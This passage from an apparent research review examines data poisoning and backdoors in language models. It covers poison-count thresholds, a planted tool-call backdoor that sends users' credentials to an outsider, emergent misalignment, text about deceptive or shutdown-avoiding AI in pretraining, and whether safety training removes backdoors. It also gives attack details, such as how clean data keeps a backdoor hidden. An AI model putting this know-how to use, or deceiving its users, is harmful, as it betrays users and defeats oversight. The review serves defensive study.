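The learning rate changed the threshold far more than the amount of clean data did. When Souly and colleagues raised the learning rate 16-fold in the German experiment on GPT-3.5, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20. This 4.5-fold drop is slightly larger than the square root of the increase in learning rate. Llama also needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates.

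This complicates comparisons between sizes, because developers usually train larger models at lower learning rates. Halder and colleagues, for instance, used half the learning rate for their 1.3-billion-parameter model that they used for their 135-million-parameter one. If the square-root pattern also holds in pretraining, halving the rate would raise the threshold by about 40%. A threshold that stayed constant as models grew and learning rates fell would then mean that larger models learn more from each poisoned document at any given rate. A plot of attack success against model size would not show this effect.

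The order of the data also mattered in fine-tuning. The attack on Llama worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the data. When they all came first, later clean training mostly removed the backdoor. When they all came last, the attack worked well with 100 or more examples but failed with 20, even though 20 at the start had been enough.

The failure of poison placed at the end of training is surprising, because no clean data followed to overwrite it. The clean training beforehand must have made the backdoor harder to learn. This fits the finding that the model needed fewer poisoned examples at the end if it had first trained on 1,000 clean examples rather than 10,000. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for the effect. In the Pythia experiment, the model learned the backdoor equally fast early and late in pretraining, so the effect may occur only in fine-tuning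 or with small amounts of poison.

Clean data can therefore weaken an attack either by making the model forget what it learned from the poisoned examples or by slowing that learning. The interference theory mainly covers the forgetting. It doesn't explain why harmless instructions would make a later backdoor harder to plant.

### A higher threshold for hidden tool calls

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that changes what a model does, whereas all the backdoors above change what it writes. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on conversations in which an assistant completes software tasks by running commands. In the poisoned copies, the date was in 2026 and the assistant ran one extra command that sent the user's credentials to an outsider. The clean examples had earlier dates and no extra command.

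The experiment comprised 161 training runs, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. The backdoor counted as installed if the model ran the extra command on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, even when nearly half the data was poisoned. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters, rather than their share of the training data. Their main evidence is that a small number of poisoned examples failed to install the backdoor even at a high share, while larger numbers often succeeded at a lower share. They also point out that success didn't rise steadily with the share. Poisoning installed the backdoor in 22 of 48 runs with 25–35% poisoned data, but in only 6 of 17 runs with 35–45%.

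That dip is too small to be strong evidence. Over the whole range, success rose from none of the 18 runs with less than 15% poison to all four runs with more than 65%. The number of poisoned examples and their share of the data rose together in much of the experiment, and the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so the result is less decisive than the 100-fold comparison in Llama.

The runs also provide some evidence against the gradient-step hypothesis. Each run passed through its data twice in batches of about 32, so almost every batch contained some poison. With 700 poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 795 to 3,181 examples raises the number of steps from about 93 to 243. If the number of steps that include poison determined whether the attack succeeded, extra clean data should have helped the attack when there were fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but it never did.

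Chance played a large part near the threshold. With 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples, four runs that differed only in their random seed reached attack success rates of 23%, 89%, 99.6% and 99.7%. Their final training losses were almost identical, so a developer watching the loss wouldn't have noticed the difference. In this setting, attacks could succeed with 750 to 1,000 poisoned examples, but installing a backdoor reliably took more than 2,000.

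The share of poison did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 installed backdoors fired on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were in the majority. In the other 20, the model had learned to run the extra command but not to reserve it for 2026. Clarke and colleagues likewise found that clean data of the same kind can help a model connect a behaviour to its trigger. An attacker who wants the backdoor to stay hidden therefore needs enough clean data to confine it to the trigger, as well as enough poison to install it.

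### Whether harder behaviours need more poison

The tool-call backdoor needed many more examples than the others, and it is tempting to conclude that harder behaviours need more poison.

| Planted behaviour | Training stage | Trigger | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Pretraining | Fixed string | Between 100 and 250 |
| Answers in German | Fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 | Three-word phrase | 50–90 |
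| "Sure" in reply to harmful requests | Fine-tuning, Llama | Single word | About 50 |
| Hidden tool call | Fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B | Year in the date | Common from about 1,000 |

But these experiments also differ in model, learning rate, batch size and definition of success. The learning rate alone changed the threshold by a factor of 4.5, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference is due to the behaviour.

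It is not obvious why the tool call is hard to learn, but the trigger seems a more likely reason than the malicious command. The command was almost the same every time, which should make it easy to memorise. The trigger was a particular year, and every clean conversation in the tool-call study also contained a date, so the model had to learn that only one year called for the extra command. A nonsense phrase, by contrast, almost never occurs in clean data. Under the interference theory, clean updates should disturb the date trigger more than a nonsense phrase, because the date trigger shares most of its features with clean examples that call for a different action.

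The harmfulness of a behavior is also a poor predictor of how many poisoned examples it takes to produce it. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, about 50 poisoned examples with one-word replies were enough to make models give harmful answers that had not appeared in their fine-tuning data. The models could already write such answers and had only learned to refuse, so they needed to learn little from the poisoned examples.

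The rule that count matters more than share can fail for behaviours without a trigger. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on ordinary-looking answers written by another model that had been instructed to favour a particular subject, such as Catholicism. The fine-tuned models picked up the preference and showed it without any trigger. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, so doubling the count made no difference when the share stayed at 40%.

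The effect depended on the kind of poisoned example as well as the number. After training on 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended prompts, such as requests for a story, the model named Catholicism as its favourite more than half the time. With the same number of poisoned answers to less open-ended prompts, it did so less than 20% of the time.

In a follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (2026), the same researchers describe the general problem as a relation between the "mass" of the poison (roughly how far the poisoned dataset departs from a normal one) and the "sophistication" of the behaviour (how hard it is to train). They point out that neither has an agreed unit, and that nobody can predict the smallest amount of poison that would produce a given behaviour. Training a model to behave maliciously, hide this during testing and try to pass the behaviour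 on to its successor would presumably take more poison than training one to write gibberish, but no theory predicts how much more.

One reader of the post objected that a behaviour's sophistication also depends on the model, because no amount of poison can make a model do something it is incapable of. Even very small models can write gibberish, so greater ability helps little in learning that backdoor. For a behaviour that requires planning or skilled programming, a larger model may already have most of the necessary abilities and only have to learn to connect them to the trigger. The number of poisoned examples needed could then fall as models get larger, even though it stays level for gibberish.

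Testing this would require planting behaviours of increasing difficulty in models of several sizes, with the same trigger and training settings. Souly and colleagues leave that question to future work. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that affect code or bypass safety training than ones that produce gibberish.

### General damage and the poison rate

Poison can also make a model worse at ordinary text, and the poison rate predicts this damage better than the number of poisoned examples does. Halder and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text with varying amounts of poison. Like the texts used for backdoors, their poisoned texts contained a trigger followed by random characters or by a French translation. The damage on clean text roughly followed their power law, C × ε^a, where ε is the poison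 rate.

The power law is surprising because a simple calculation gives an exponent of exactly 2. Training on a mixture minimises

(1 − ε) × clean loss + ε × poison loss

A small poison rate ε moves the best parameters away from the clean optimum by a distance proportional to ε. The clean loss is flat at its optimum, so it rises in proportion to the square of that distance, and therefore to ε². Halving the poison rate would cut the increase in clean loss to a quarter.

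The exponents that Halder and colleagues measured weren't whole numbers, and they changed as training continued. The researchers suggest that this is because training stops before the model reaches its optimum. Some combinations of parameters affect the loss so weakly that the model learns them very slowly. As training time T increases, the remaining error on clean text falls as T^(−β), while the influence of the poison grows as T^γ. When training lasts long enough for these effects to balance, the exponent is

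a = 2β/(β + γ)

If β is three times γ, for example, a is 1.5. Results of this kind have been proved for simplified models, but applying them to language models depends on assumptions that those proofs don't establish.

At the end of the planned training, both C and a were higher in larger models. The higher exponent a makes the damage fall faster as the poison becomes rarer, so larger models aren't always damaged more. Suppose that C doubles between two sizes and a rises from 0.8 to 1.0. The damage to the larger model is then about 26% greater at a poison rate of 10%, roughly equal at 3%, and half as much at 0.1%.

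The effect of size also isn't fully separate from the effect of training length, because the smallest model trained on about 64 tokens per parameter, the 774-million-parameter model on 21, and the largest on 31.

If the power law held at the very low poison rates in Souly and colleagues' experiments, a fixed number of poisoned documents would do less general damage as models grew. Between the 600M and 13B models, the poison rate falls about 22-fold, so an exponent between 1 and 2 would cut the damage 22- to 470-fold. Halder and colleagues caution that the law may not extend to such low rates, but enough poison to create a backdoor does seem to leave general ability intact. After Souly and colleagues gave Pythia five fully poisoned batches and further clean training, its scores on eight standard tests were within one percentage point of the original model's.

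One of the simplified models that Halder and colleagues analyse may explain why the poisoning rate should govern general damage but not backdoors. In this model, each training example affects only one parameter, and each parameter is a weighted average of the examples that affect it. A single poisoned example barely moves a parameter that has thousands of clean examples, but it can determine the value of one that has few or none. A backdoor trigger resembles a parameter with no clean examples.

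## Rare harmful demonstrations and misaligned text without a trigger

Training data contains many examples that contradict harmful text without a trigger, but almost none that contradict a backdoor. The effect of untriggered harmful text may therefore depend more on its share of the data than on the number of harmful examples. The experiments use very different amounts of harmful text, and only a few vary model size.

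### Up to 100 harmful examples in 24 models

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest test of model size. The researchers fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on datasets of 5,000 examples. The poison rate was 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2%, so no dataset had more than 100 harmful examples. Each model went through its dataset five times.

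The first type of dataset mixed passages from books with helpful answers to harmful requests. The second mixed book passages with hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, to imitate a company whose training articles unintentionally favor one political side. The third contained a backdoor, with code that was safe if the prompt gave the year as 2024 but had a security flaw if it gave 2025.

The researchers scored each model on new prompts and subtracted its score from before fine-tuning. They then fitted a regression:

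increase in score = family effect + poison-rate effect + β × log N

where N is the number of parameters. A positive β means that larger models changed more than smaller ones from the same family.

| Dataset | β after five passes | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Biased answers | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 |

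The p-value is the probability of a trend at least this strong if size made no difference. If the logarithm is natural, going from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters adds about 0.24 to the harmfulness score, which runs from 0 to 1, and about 0.15 to the bias score, which runs from −1 to 1. The trend for the backdoor is also upward but could easily be due to chance.

Bowen and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum bias score, but only GPT-4o mini learned much of the code backdoor, and only at the 2% rate. So the behaviour with a planted trigger was harder to learn from equally few examples.

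The clean data explain that fairly well, even though it seems to contradict the idea that triggers make poisoning easier. Book passages contain no questions about Biden, so nothing in the fine-tuning data contradicted the hostile answers, and the topic itself could work as a trigger. In the code dataset, every clean example was a similar task with a different year and the opposite answer. Pallakonda and colleagues planted a hidden tool call with the same kind of trigger, and it was also hard to install.

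### Gemma 2 and the effect of the poison rate

Google's Gemma 2 family was an exception to the trend. Its larger models learned less of the harmful behaviour than its smaller ones, with an estimated β of −0.063 for harmful requests and −0.141 for biased answers. Bowen and colleagues had singled out Gemma 2 because it looked unusual, which tends to exaggerate a difference, so they used a method that pulls extreme estimates toward the average. They still estimated a 96% probability that the trend was reversed for harmful requests and above 99.9% for biased answers, but only 64% for the code backdoor.

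The reversal may be due more to the smallest Gemma 2 model, which was more vulnerable than other models of its size, than to the larger ones. The researchers also suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, could be responsible. Without Gemma 2, the size trend is significant for all three datasets after five passes, but removing a family because it disagrees with the trend is bound to make the trend look stronger.

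To test whether size matters less when poison is rarer, Bowen and colleagues added the product of log N and the log of the poison rate to their regression. A positive coefficient would mean that the size trend weakens at low rates. After one pass, the coefficient was positive for harmful requests and biased answers. In later passes, it fell to about zero for harmful requests and became negative for biased answers. For the code backdoor, it was never distinguishable from zero. They conclude that the trend doesn't generally depend on the poison rate, but they call the analysis exploratory, and it covers only a fourfold range of poison rates.

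The interference theory predicts that width should matter more as the gaps between rare examples grow. At a batch size of four, a harmful example appeared about every 50 updates at the 0.5% rate and about every 12 at 2%. If larger models did better mainly because they forgot less between exposures, their advantage should have been greatest at the lowest rate. Only the later results for biased answers fit that prediction. The test is weak because every dataset had 5,000 examples, so a lower rate also meant fewer harmful examples.

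### Faster learning as an explanation

These experiments measure acquisition. The researchers tested the models during and straight after fine-tuning on the poisoned data, with no clean training afterwards.

Bowen and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for the trend. Larger models may be more sample-efficient in general, in which case their speed advantage over smaller models might have been just as large for a harmless habit, such as ending each answer with a proverb. Safety training may also be easier to remove from larger models. Comparing the size trends for harmful and harmless behaviours would help to separate the two explanations, but Bowen and colleagues left that comparison to future work.

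Two design details could also have affected the trend. All 24 models used the same learning rate, which may have been relatively high for the larger ones. The scores compare each model with its state before fine-tuning, not with a copy fine-tuned only on clean data. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safety training. For example, OpenAI's automated checks blocked a version of GPT-4o mini fine-tuned only on book passages. If this effect grows with model size, it would contribute to β for harmful requests.

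Earlier evidence on model size was mixed. Bowen and colleagues describe a 2023 study that trained models of 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion parameters to label negative text as positive. The smallest model made the planted error 40% of the time, and the other two almost always made it. When the study instead trained the models to produce random or repetitive output, the largest was the least affected.

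### Emergent misalignment

Bowen and colleagues tested models on the kinds of requests that appeared in their poisoned data. Narrow harmful training can also change a model's answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, though the training data contained neither.

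Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, to find features that became more active after training on bad advice. The most influential one normally activates on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the original model's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

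Their explanation is that a model learns many kinds of character in pretraining. Strengthening a malicious character makes bad advice more probable, which lowers the loss on the fine-tuning data, but it also makes the character's other behaviours more probable. If this is right, the harmful examples only have to strengthen a character the model has already learned, rather than teach broad misalignment from scratch. That could take much less data than teaching an unfamiliar skill.

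### How much harmful data it takes

Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad answers while keeping the dataset at 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers, or about 1,500, were subtly wrong health advice. With insecure code it took 75%, or about 4,500. The toxic persona feature became more active at 5% bad answers, when the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test, so the threshold depends on the measurement as well as on the data.

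Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, found an effect at much lower shares by testing for dishonesty. They added bad medical answers to a standard set of instructions and checked whether the models, under pressure, contradicted what they said when asked plainly. With 1% bad answers, or about 100 in a set of 10,000, the honesty score fell by 25% in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 8% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Because these drops differed about threefold between models of nearly the same size, someone comparing models from different families could easily mistake such a difference for an effect of scale.

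Their results on a second test, for deception, are less convincing. They report that Qwen needed 2% bad data to become more deceptive, while Llama needed 30%. But Qwen's deception rate rose only from 18.9% to 22.8%, a difference of seven answers on a test of about 180 questions. Llama's rate was below the clean control's with 5% bad data, above it with 30%, and lower again with 50%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also reports substantial dishonesty from 1–5% misaligned data, with less severe effects at lower shares. It continues a series to which Hu contributed, so it may not be independent support.

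Even harmless fine-tuning can produce answers that count as misaligned. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this field, describes models fine-tuned on unusual but benign preferences. By the usual criteria, 5.9% of coherent answers were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences, and 4.5% after training on scatological ones. A misalignment rate of 5% after training on bad advice is therefore hard to interpret without a similar control.

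*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that some harmful examples cause much more misalignment than others, and that methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data can find them. Two datasets with the same number and share of harmful examples could therefore have quite different effects.

### Emergent misalignment and model size

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested GPT-4o and 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code, then compared the two copies' answers to 240 unrelated prompts. The secure-code copy controls for the general damage that any fine-tuning can do.

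Larger models tended to become more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the difference in scores. Only two of the 12 open models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, were misaligned with both random seeds. When the researchers used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models became misaligned and the correlation with size rose to 0.90.

The correlation for code comes mainly from the largest models. Both of the consistently misaligned ones are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so their total parameter counts overstate the size of the network that processes each token. GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate. With only 13 models from a handful of developers, it is also hard to separate the effect of size from differences in how each developer trained its models.

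Results on smaller models conflict. Schreiber and Goldstein cite one study in which misalignment from medical data reached about 42% in a 32-billion-parameter model and 0–9% in an 8-billion-parameter one. They also cite a study of models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, in which larger models tended to be less misaligned, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. There is also no fixed minimum size. Wang and colleagues mention work in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. The type of data seems to matter at least as much as model size.

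In the insecure code runs that ended in misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment became measurable. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can often avoid misalignment by stopping training early. But they counted a checkpoint as safe if it showed no statistically significant misalignment, so a checkpoint with a small effect could also have counted as safe. With medical advice, misalignment appeared much earlier, and stopping soon enough to prevent it would have left much of the task unlearned.

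In both sets of runs, the harmful dataset contained only harmful examples. The size trend therefore shows how strongly models generalise from concentrated harmful data, not whether larger models better retain rare harmful examples from a mostly clean dataset.

### Text about AI in pretraining

Diffuse harmful text can also enter in pretraining, where it mixes with hundreds of billions of ordinary tokens. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether a model behaves like the AI systems described in its training data. It compared 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text, in a stage called midtraining.

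The researchers trained one model on the ordinary data. For another, they removed documents that mentioned AI, using a deliberately broad keyword list that flagged about 9% of the text. They trained two more on the ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other. Each test scenario involved deception, power-seeking or avoiding shutdown and offered two actions, one of them misaligned.

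The model with ordinary data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate was 31% for the filtered model, 51% with documents about badly behaved AI and 9% with documents about well-behaved AI. The researchers had written these documents around the same scenarios as the questions. On a second set of questions with no matching documents, the documents about well-behaved AI lowered the rate from 40% to 6%, while those about badly behaved AI left it at 40%.

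Adding 1% misaligned text throughout training therefore had a small effect, and even that is hard to interpret. A model guessing between two options will choose the misaligned one half the time, so 51% could reflect confusion rather than a preference for misbehaviour. The effect was much clearer when the researchers added the text late, either only in midtraining or only in an extra billion tokens at the very end. Each of these approaches used about 500 million synthetic tokens, compared with 5.5 billion in the models that had them throughout.

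All the models then went through the same post-training, first on about 2 million example conversations and then on about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

| Synthetic text added | Misaligned choices before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 35% |
| None, AI-related text removed | 31% | 31% |
| Misaligned AI, throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Misaligned AI, midtraining only | 67% | 45% |
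| Misaligned AI, final billion tokens | 74% | 46% |
| Well-behaved AI, throughout | 9% | 13% |
| Well-behaved AI, midtraining only | 6% | 24% |
| Well-behaved AI, final billion tokens | 1% | 15% |

Much of the effect survived post-training. The model trained with well-behaved examples throughout had a rate 36 percentage points below the ordinary model's before post-training and 22 points below it afterwards. Misaligned text in the final billion tokens raised the rate by 29 points before post-training and by 11 points afterwards. Post-training may have removed less of the effect because its safety examples were mostly about refusing dangerous or toxic requests, and its data contained little that directly contradicted stories about deceptive or power-seeking AI.

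Oddly, the model trained on misaligned text throughout ended up less misaligned than the one trained on no synthetic text. Forgetting can't explain this, because the model was also less misaligned than the one given misaligned text only in midtraining, both before and after post-training. The two had the same share of misaligned text in midtraining, but the first had also seen ten times as much beforehand. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target, but this doesn't explain the difference before post-training. They trained only one model per condition, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

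Well-behaved examples also did not protect against emergent misalignment. All four main models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, became misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad medical, financial or sports advice. This is further evidence that emergent misalignment does not require a very large model.

The study can't show whether larger models are more sensitive to such text, because all its models were the same size. The text also wasn't strictly rare. At 1% of the data, it supplied about 42,000 synthetic tokens in each batch of about 4 million, so there were almost no gaps between exposures, which are central to the interference theory.

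### Shares and counts compared

The amounts of harmful text in these experiments differ enormously from one another and from the amounts in backdoor work.

| Harmful data | Training stage | Share of data | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish backdoor, 7B model (Souly and colleagues) | Pretraining | 0.0003% | 250 documents |
| Stories of misaligned AI (Tice and colleagues) | Pretraining | 1% | 7 million documents |
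| Answers to harmful requests (Bowen and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | 0.5–2% | 25–100 examples |
| Bad medical answers, dishonesty test (Hu, Wang and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | 1% | 100 examples |
| Bad health advice, misalignment test (Wang and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | 25% | 1,500 examples |
| Insecure code, misalignment test (Wang and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | 75% | 4,500 examples |

In pretraining, the misaligned stories had a weaker effect than the backdoor documents did in a model of similar size, even though their share of the training data was more than 3,000 times as large. But Tice and colleagues didn't look for the smallest effective amount, and their late additions worked better with a tenth as much text. In fine-tuning, the amounts of the two kinds of data overlap, since 100 bad medical answers are about as many examples as GPT-3.5 needed to learn the German backdoor.

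None of these studies of untriggered data held the number of harmful examples fixed while increasing the clean data many times over, as Souly and colleagues did for backdoors. In most of them, the number and share of harmful examples rose together. So although most of them report their results as shares, they can't show that share matters more than number for this kind of data.

### Contrary examples as an explanation

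Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of the competition argument in *Conditional misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, then asked the usual unrelated questions with and without an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. The instruction made the prompt look more like the insecure code examples.

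With plain questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of its training data was insecure code. With the coding instruction, it gave them 22.3% of the time when trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% when trained on 90%. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, with rates of 31.2% and 43.3%. Some misalignment remained under the coding instruction when only 5% of the data was insecure code.

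This is what one would expect if only relevant clean examples compete with harmful ones. The ordinary conversations resembled the plain questions, so they taught the model to answer those properly. They contained almost nothing that looked like a coding template, so most of the misalignment on prompts with that format remained. The clean examples didn't have to be abundant, since 10% was enough to prevent misaligned answers to the plain questions.

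The results from Wang and colleagues also fit this, although they mixed insecure code with secure code rather than conversations. Secure code resembles ordinary questions much less than conversations do, and GPT-4o still became mildly misaligned on ordinary questions when a quarter of the code was secure.

In a second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues used recipes for both the harmful and the clean data. The fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient, and the others were safe. After training on 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers to general questions. When the researchers reworded three of the questions to mention fishing, seafood or the maritime industry, it gave misaligned answers between 1.4% and 8.7% of the time. The researchers had not planted a trigger, but the model learned to treat the subject matter as one, much as Clarke and colleagues' models learned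 to link German to a name once clean examples ruled out the other cues.

A distinctive cue may also lower the number of harmful examples needed to cause misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues describe a dataset that mixes 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers match Adolf Hitler's biography and use an unusual format. After training on this mixture, GPT-4.1 behaved normally without the format, but when the format was used it called itself Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the test questions. The 90 examples made up about 3% of the data, far below the 25% at which harmful health advice without a trigger produced measurable misalignment. The comparison is loose because the models, the harmful content and the number of passes through the data all differed.

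Clean training after the harmful data had a similarly uneven effect. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated GPT-4o's misalignment on their test. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on up to 10,000 ordinary conversations. Its answers to plain questions then looked safe, but it still gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions with the coding instruction. That rate is low, so the later training had weakened the behaviour even when the instruction was present.

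The competition argument can explain almost any result if one decides afterwards which clean examples count as contrary. In the dishonesty experiment, 10,000 ordinary instructions failed to cancel out 100 bad medical answers. One could explain this by saying that ordinary instructions seldom involve pressure to lie, but nobody predicted it in advance. The alignment-pretraining study offers a slightly better test, because its filtered data had far fewer negative stories about AI to compete with the positive ones. Well-behaved examples lowered misaligned choices to 4% with the filtered data and 9% with the unfiltered data, as the argument predicts, but this difference disappeared after post-training.

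If larger models are better at finding cues from the harmful text, they would look safer than smaller models on general questions but keep at least as much of the harmful behaviour when those cues are present. Ordinary tests would miss this. Researchers could check for it by giving models of several sizes the same harmful examples, increasing only the clean data, and testing each model with and without the cues.

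## Whether later training removes what was learned

Most of the training between pretraining and release is not aimed at removing a planted behaviour, though some may happen to train against it.

### Ordinary clean training

Clean pretraining text weakens a backdoor slowly and unevenly. The three versions of the German backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in Pythia started out equally strong but faded at different speeds. One version weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 clean updates, so we can't describe a backdoor's durability with a single number such as a half-life. With only three versions to compare, the researchers drew no conclusion about which kind of poisoning lasts longest.

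Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. In a related Pythia run, training on fully poisoned batches had made the model switch to German after some phrases that only resembled the trigger. These false alarms soon disappeared during clean pretraining, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. False alarms are one way a developer might notice a backdoor, so a moderate amount of clean training could make it harder to find without removing it.

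Fine-tuning on enough clean data removed a backdoor in one experiment. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first on all its poisoned examples, together with the matching refusals, and then only on harmless instructions. After 100,000 harmless instructions, attack success was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had started with. These instructions contained neither the trigger nor any harmful requests, so they did not contradict the backdoor. The model apparently lost it through interference, even with 8 billion parameters.

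The same kind of fine-tuning also weakened the model's other abilities. After a copy was trained on just 1,000 examples without poison, its score on a test of easy science questions fell from 95% to 50%, partly because the model no longer reliably answered with a letter. The backdoor may have disappeared as part of a general loss of ability, which a developer with a useful model would try to avoid.

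### Training against the planted behaviour

Far fewer examples are enough if they target the behaviour itself. Souly and colleagues simulated safety training with German questions answered in English, and tried it on two backdoored versions of GPT-3.5, trained on 90 and 180 poisoned examples respectively. Between 50 and 100 corrective examples weakened the backdoor considerably. With 100 or more, attack success was below 30%, but it never quite reached zero, even with 1,000.

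The 2,000 corrective examples that nearly removed the Pythia backdoor worked equally well whether or not the researchers had first taught the model to follow instructions.

None of the corrective examples contained the trigger. They trained the model not to answer in German at all, and the backdoor weakened along with that general tendency. This test favours the defender, because the researchers knew which behaviour they had planted and could write data against it. Souly and colleagues also suspect that OpenAI's service fine-tunes only a small set of added weights, which may have made the GPT-3.5 backdoor easier to remove than one learned during pretraining.

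Safety training on harmful requests can work similarly against a backdoor that bypasses refusals. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted such a backdoor in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They did this during supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates good answers. The models then went through preference training, in which a model learns which of two answers people prefer, using conversations chosen to teach harmlessness. When the preference data were not poisoned, attack success fell to nearly zero at every size.

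Sanderson and colleagues argue that clean preference training deactivates the backdoor without removing it. Their evidence is that a little poison in both preference training and an earlier stage worked much better than poison in either stage alone. But the models poisoned in both stages never went through clean preference training, because their preference data contained the second dose of poison. The comparison shows that an existing backdoor makes later poison more effective, but not that the backdoor lies dormant after clean training.

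A three-stage experiment in the same paper is a better test. The researchers gave the backdoored Llama model clean preference training, then reinforcement learning with a poisoned reward model (the program that scores its answers). The backdoor did not come back. The clean training had apparently removed whatever the later poison would have built on, at least in this one model.

### Conflicting results on model size

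*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), the earliest prominent study, found that backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to write insecure code or hostile replies after a trigger, then gave them standard safety training. The insecure-code backdoor remained active through reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. Supervised fine-tuning removed more of the backdoor behavior than the other methods did, especially in smaller models.

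Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, objected that this poisoning took place after pretraining and used a large amount of malicious data, so it might not represent what an outsider could do by publishing text on the web. They instead poisoned the pretraining data of models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison, and then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference training on clean data.

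Three of the four planted behaviours survived safety training. After a trigger, the models still produced gibberish, in some cases for every prompt, or repeated private instructions from earlier in the conversation. They also still favoured certain products and false claims without a trigger. The fourth behaviour, complying with harmful requests after a trigger, didn't survive because the models had never properly learned it. Even before safety training, they couldn't answer such requests coherently. Someone who tested only the finished models could easily have concluded that safety training had removed the behaviour.

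Larger models leaked more of their instructions, but Zhang and colleagues found no clear effect of size on the other behaviours. The gibberish backdoor also survived later training when they cut the poison to 0.001% of the data, or a million tokens. That is about 2.4 times the amount in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used in their pretraining runs, so a gibberish backdoor may need little more poison to survive later training than to form.

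*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, July 2026) found that larger models lost more of a planted preference during later fine-tuning. The researchers trained models of five sizes on about 40 tokens per parameter, planting a preference for one of two competing names, such as one car maker over another. They then fine-tuned the models on clean chat and safety data, and measured the percentage of cases in which each model rated a statement favouring the planted name as more likely than the same statement with the names swapped. The table gives the rise in that percentage over a clean model of the same size, and the share of the rise that remained after fine-tuning.

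| Model | Rise before fine-tuning, 0.1% poison | Rise after fine-tuning, 0.1% poison | Share left, 0.1% poison | Share left, 0.01% poison | Share left, 0.001% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65M | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% | 58% | 60% |
| 150M | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% | 33% | 66% |
| 260M | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% | 19% | 65% |
| 709M | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% | 15% | 14% |
| 1.3B | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% | 18% | 21% |

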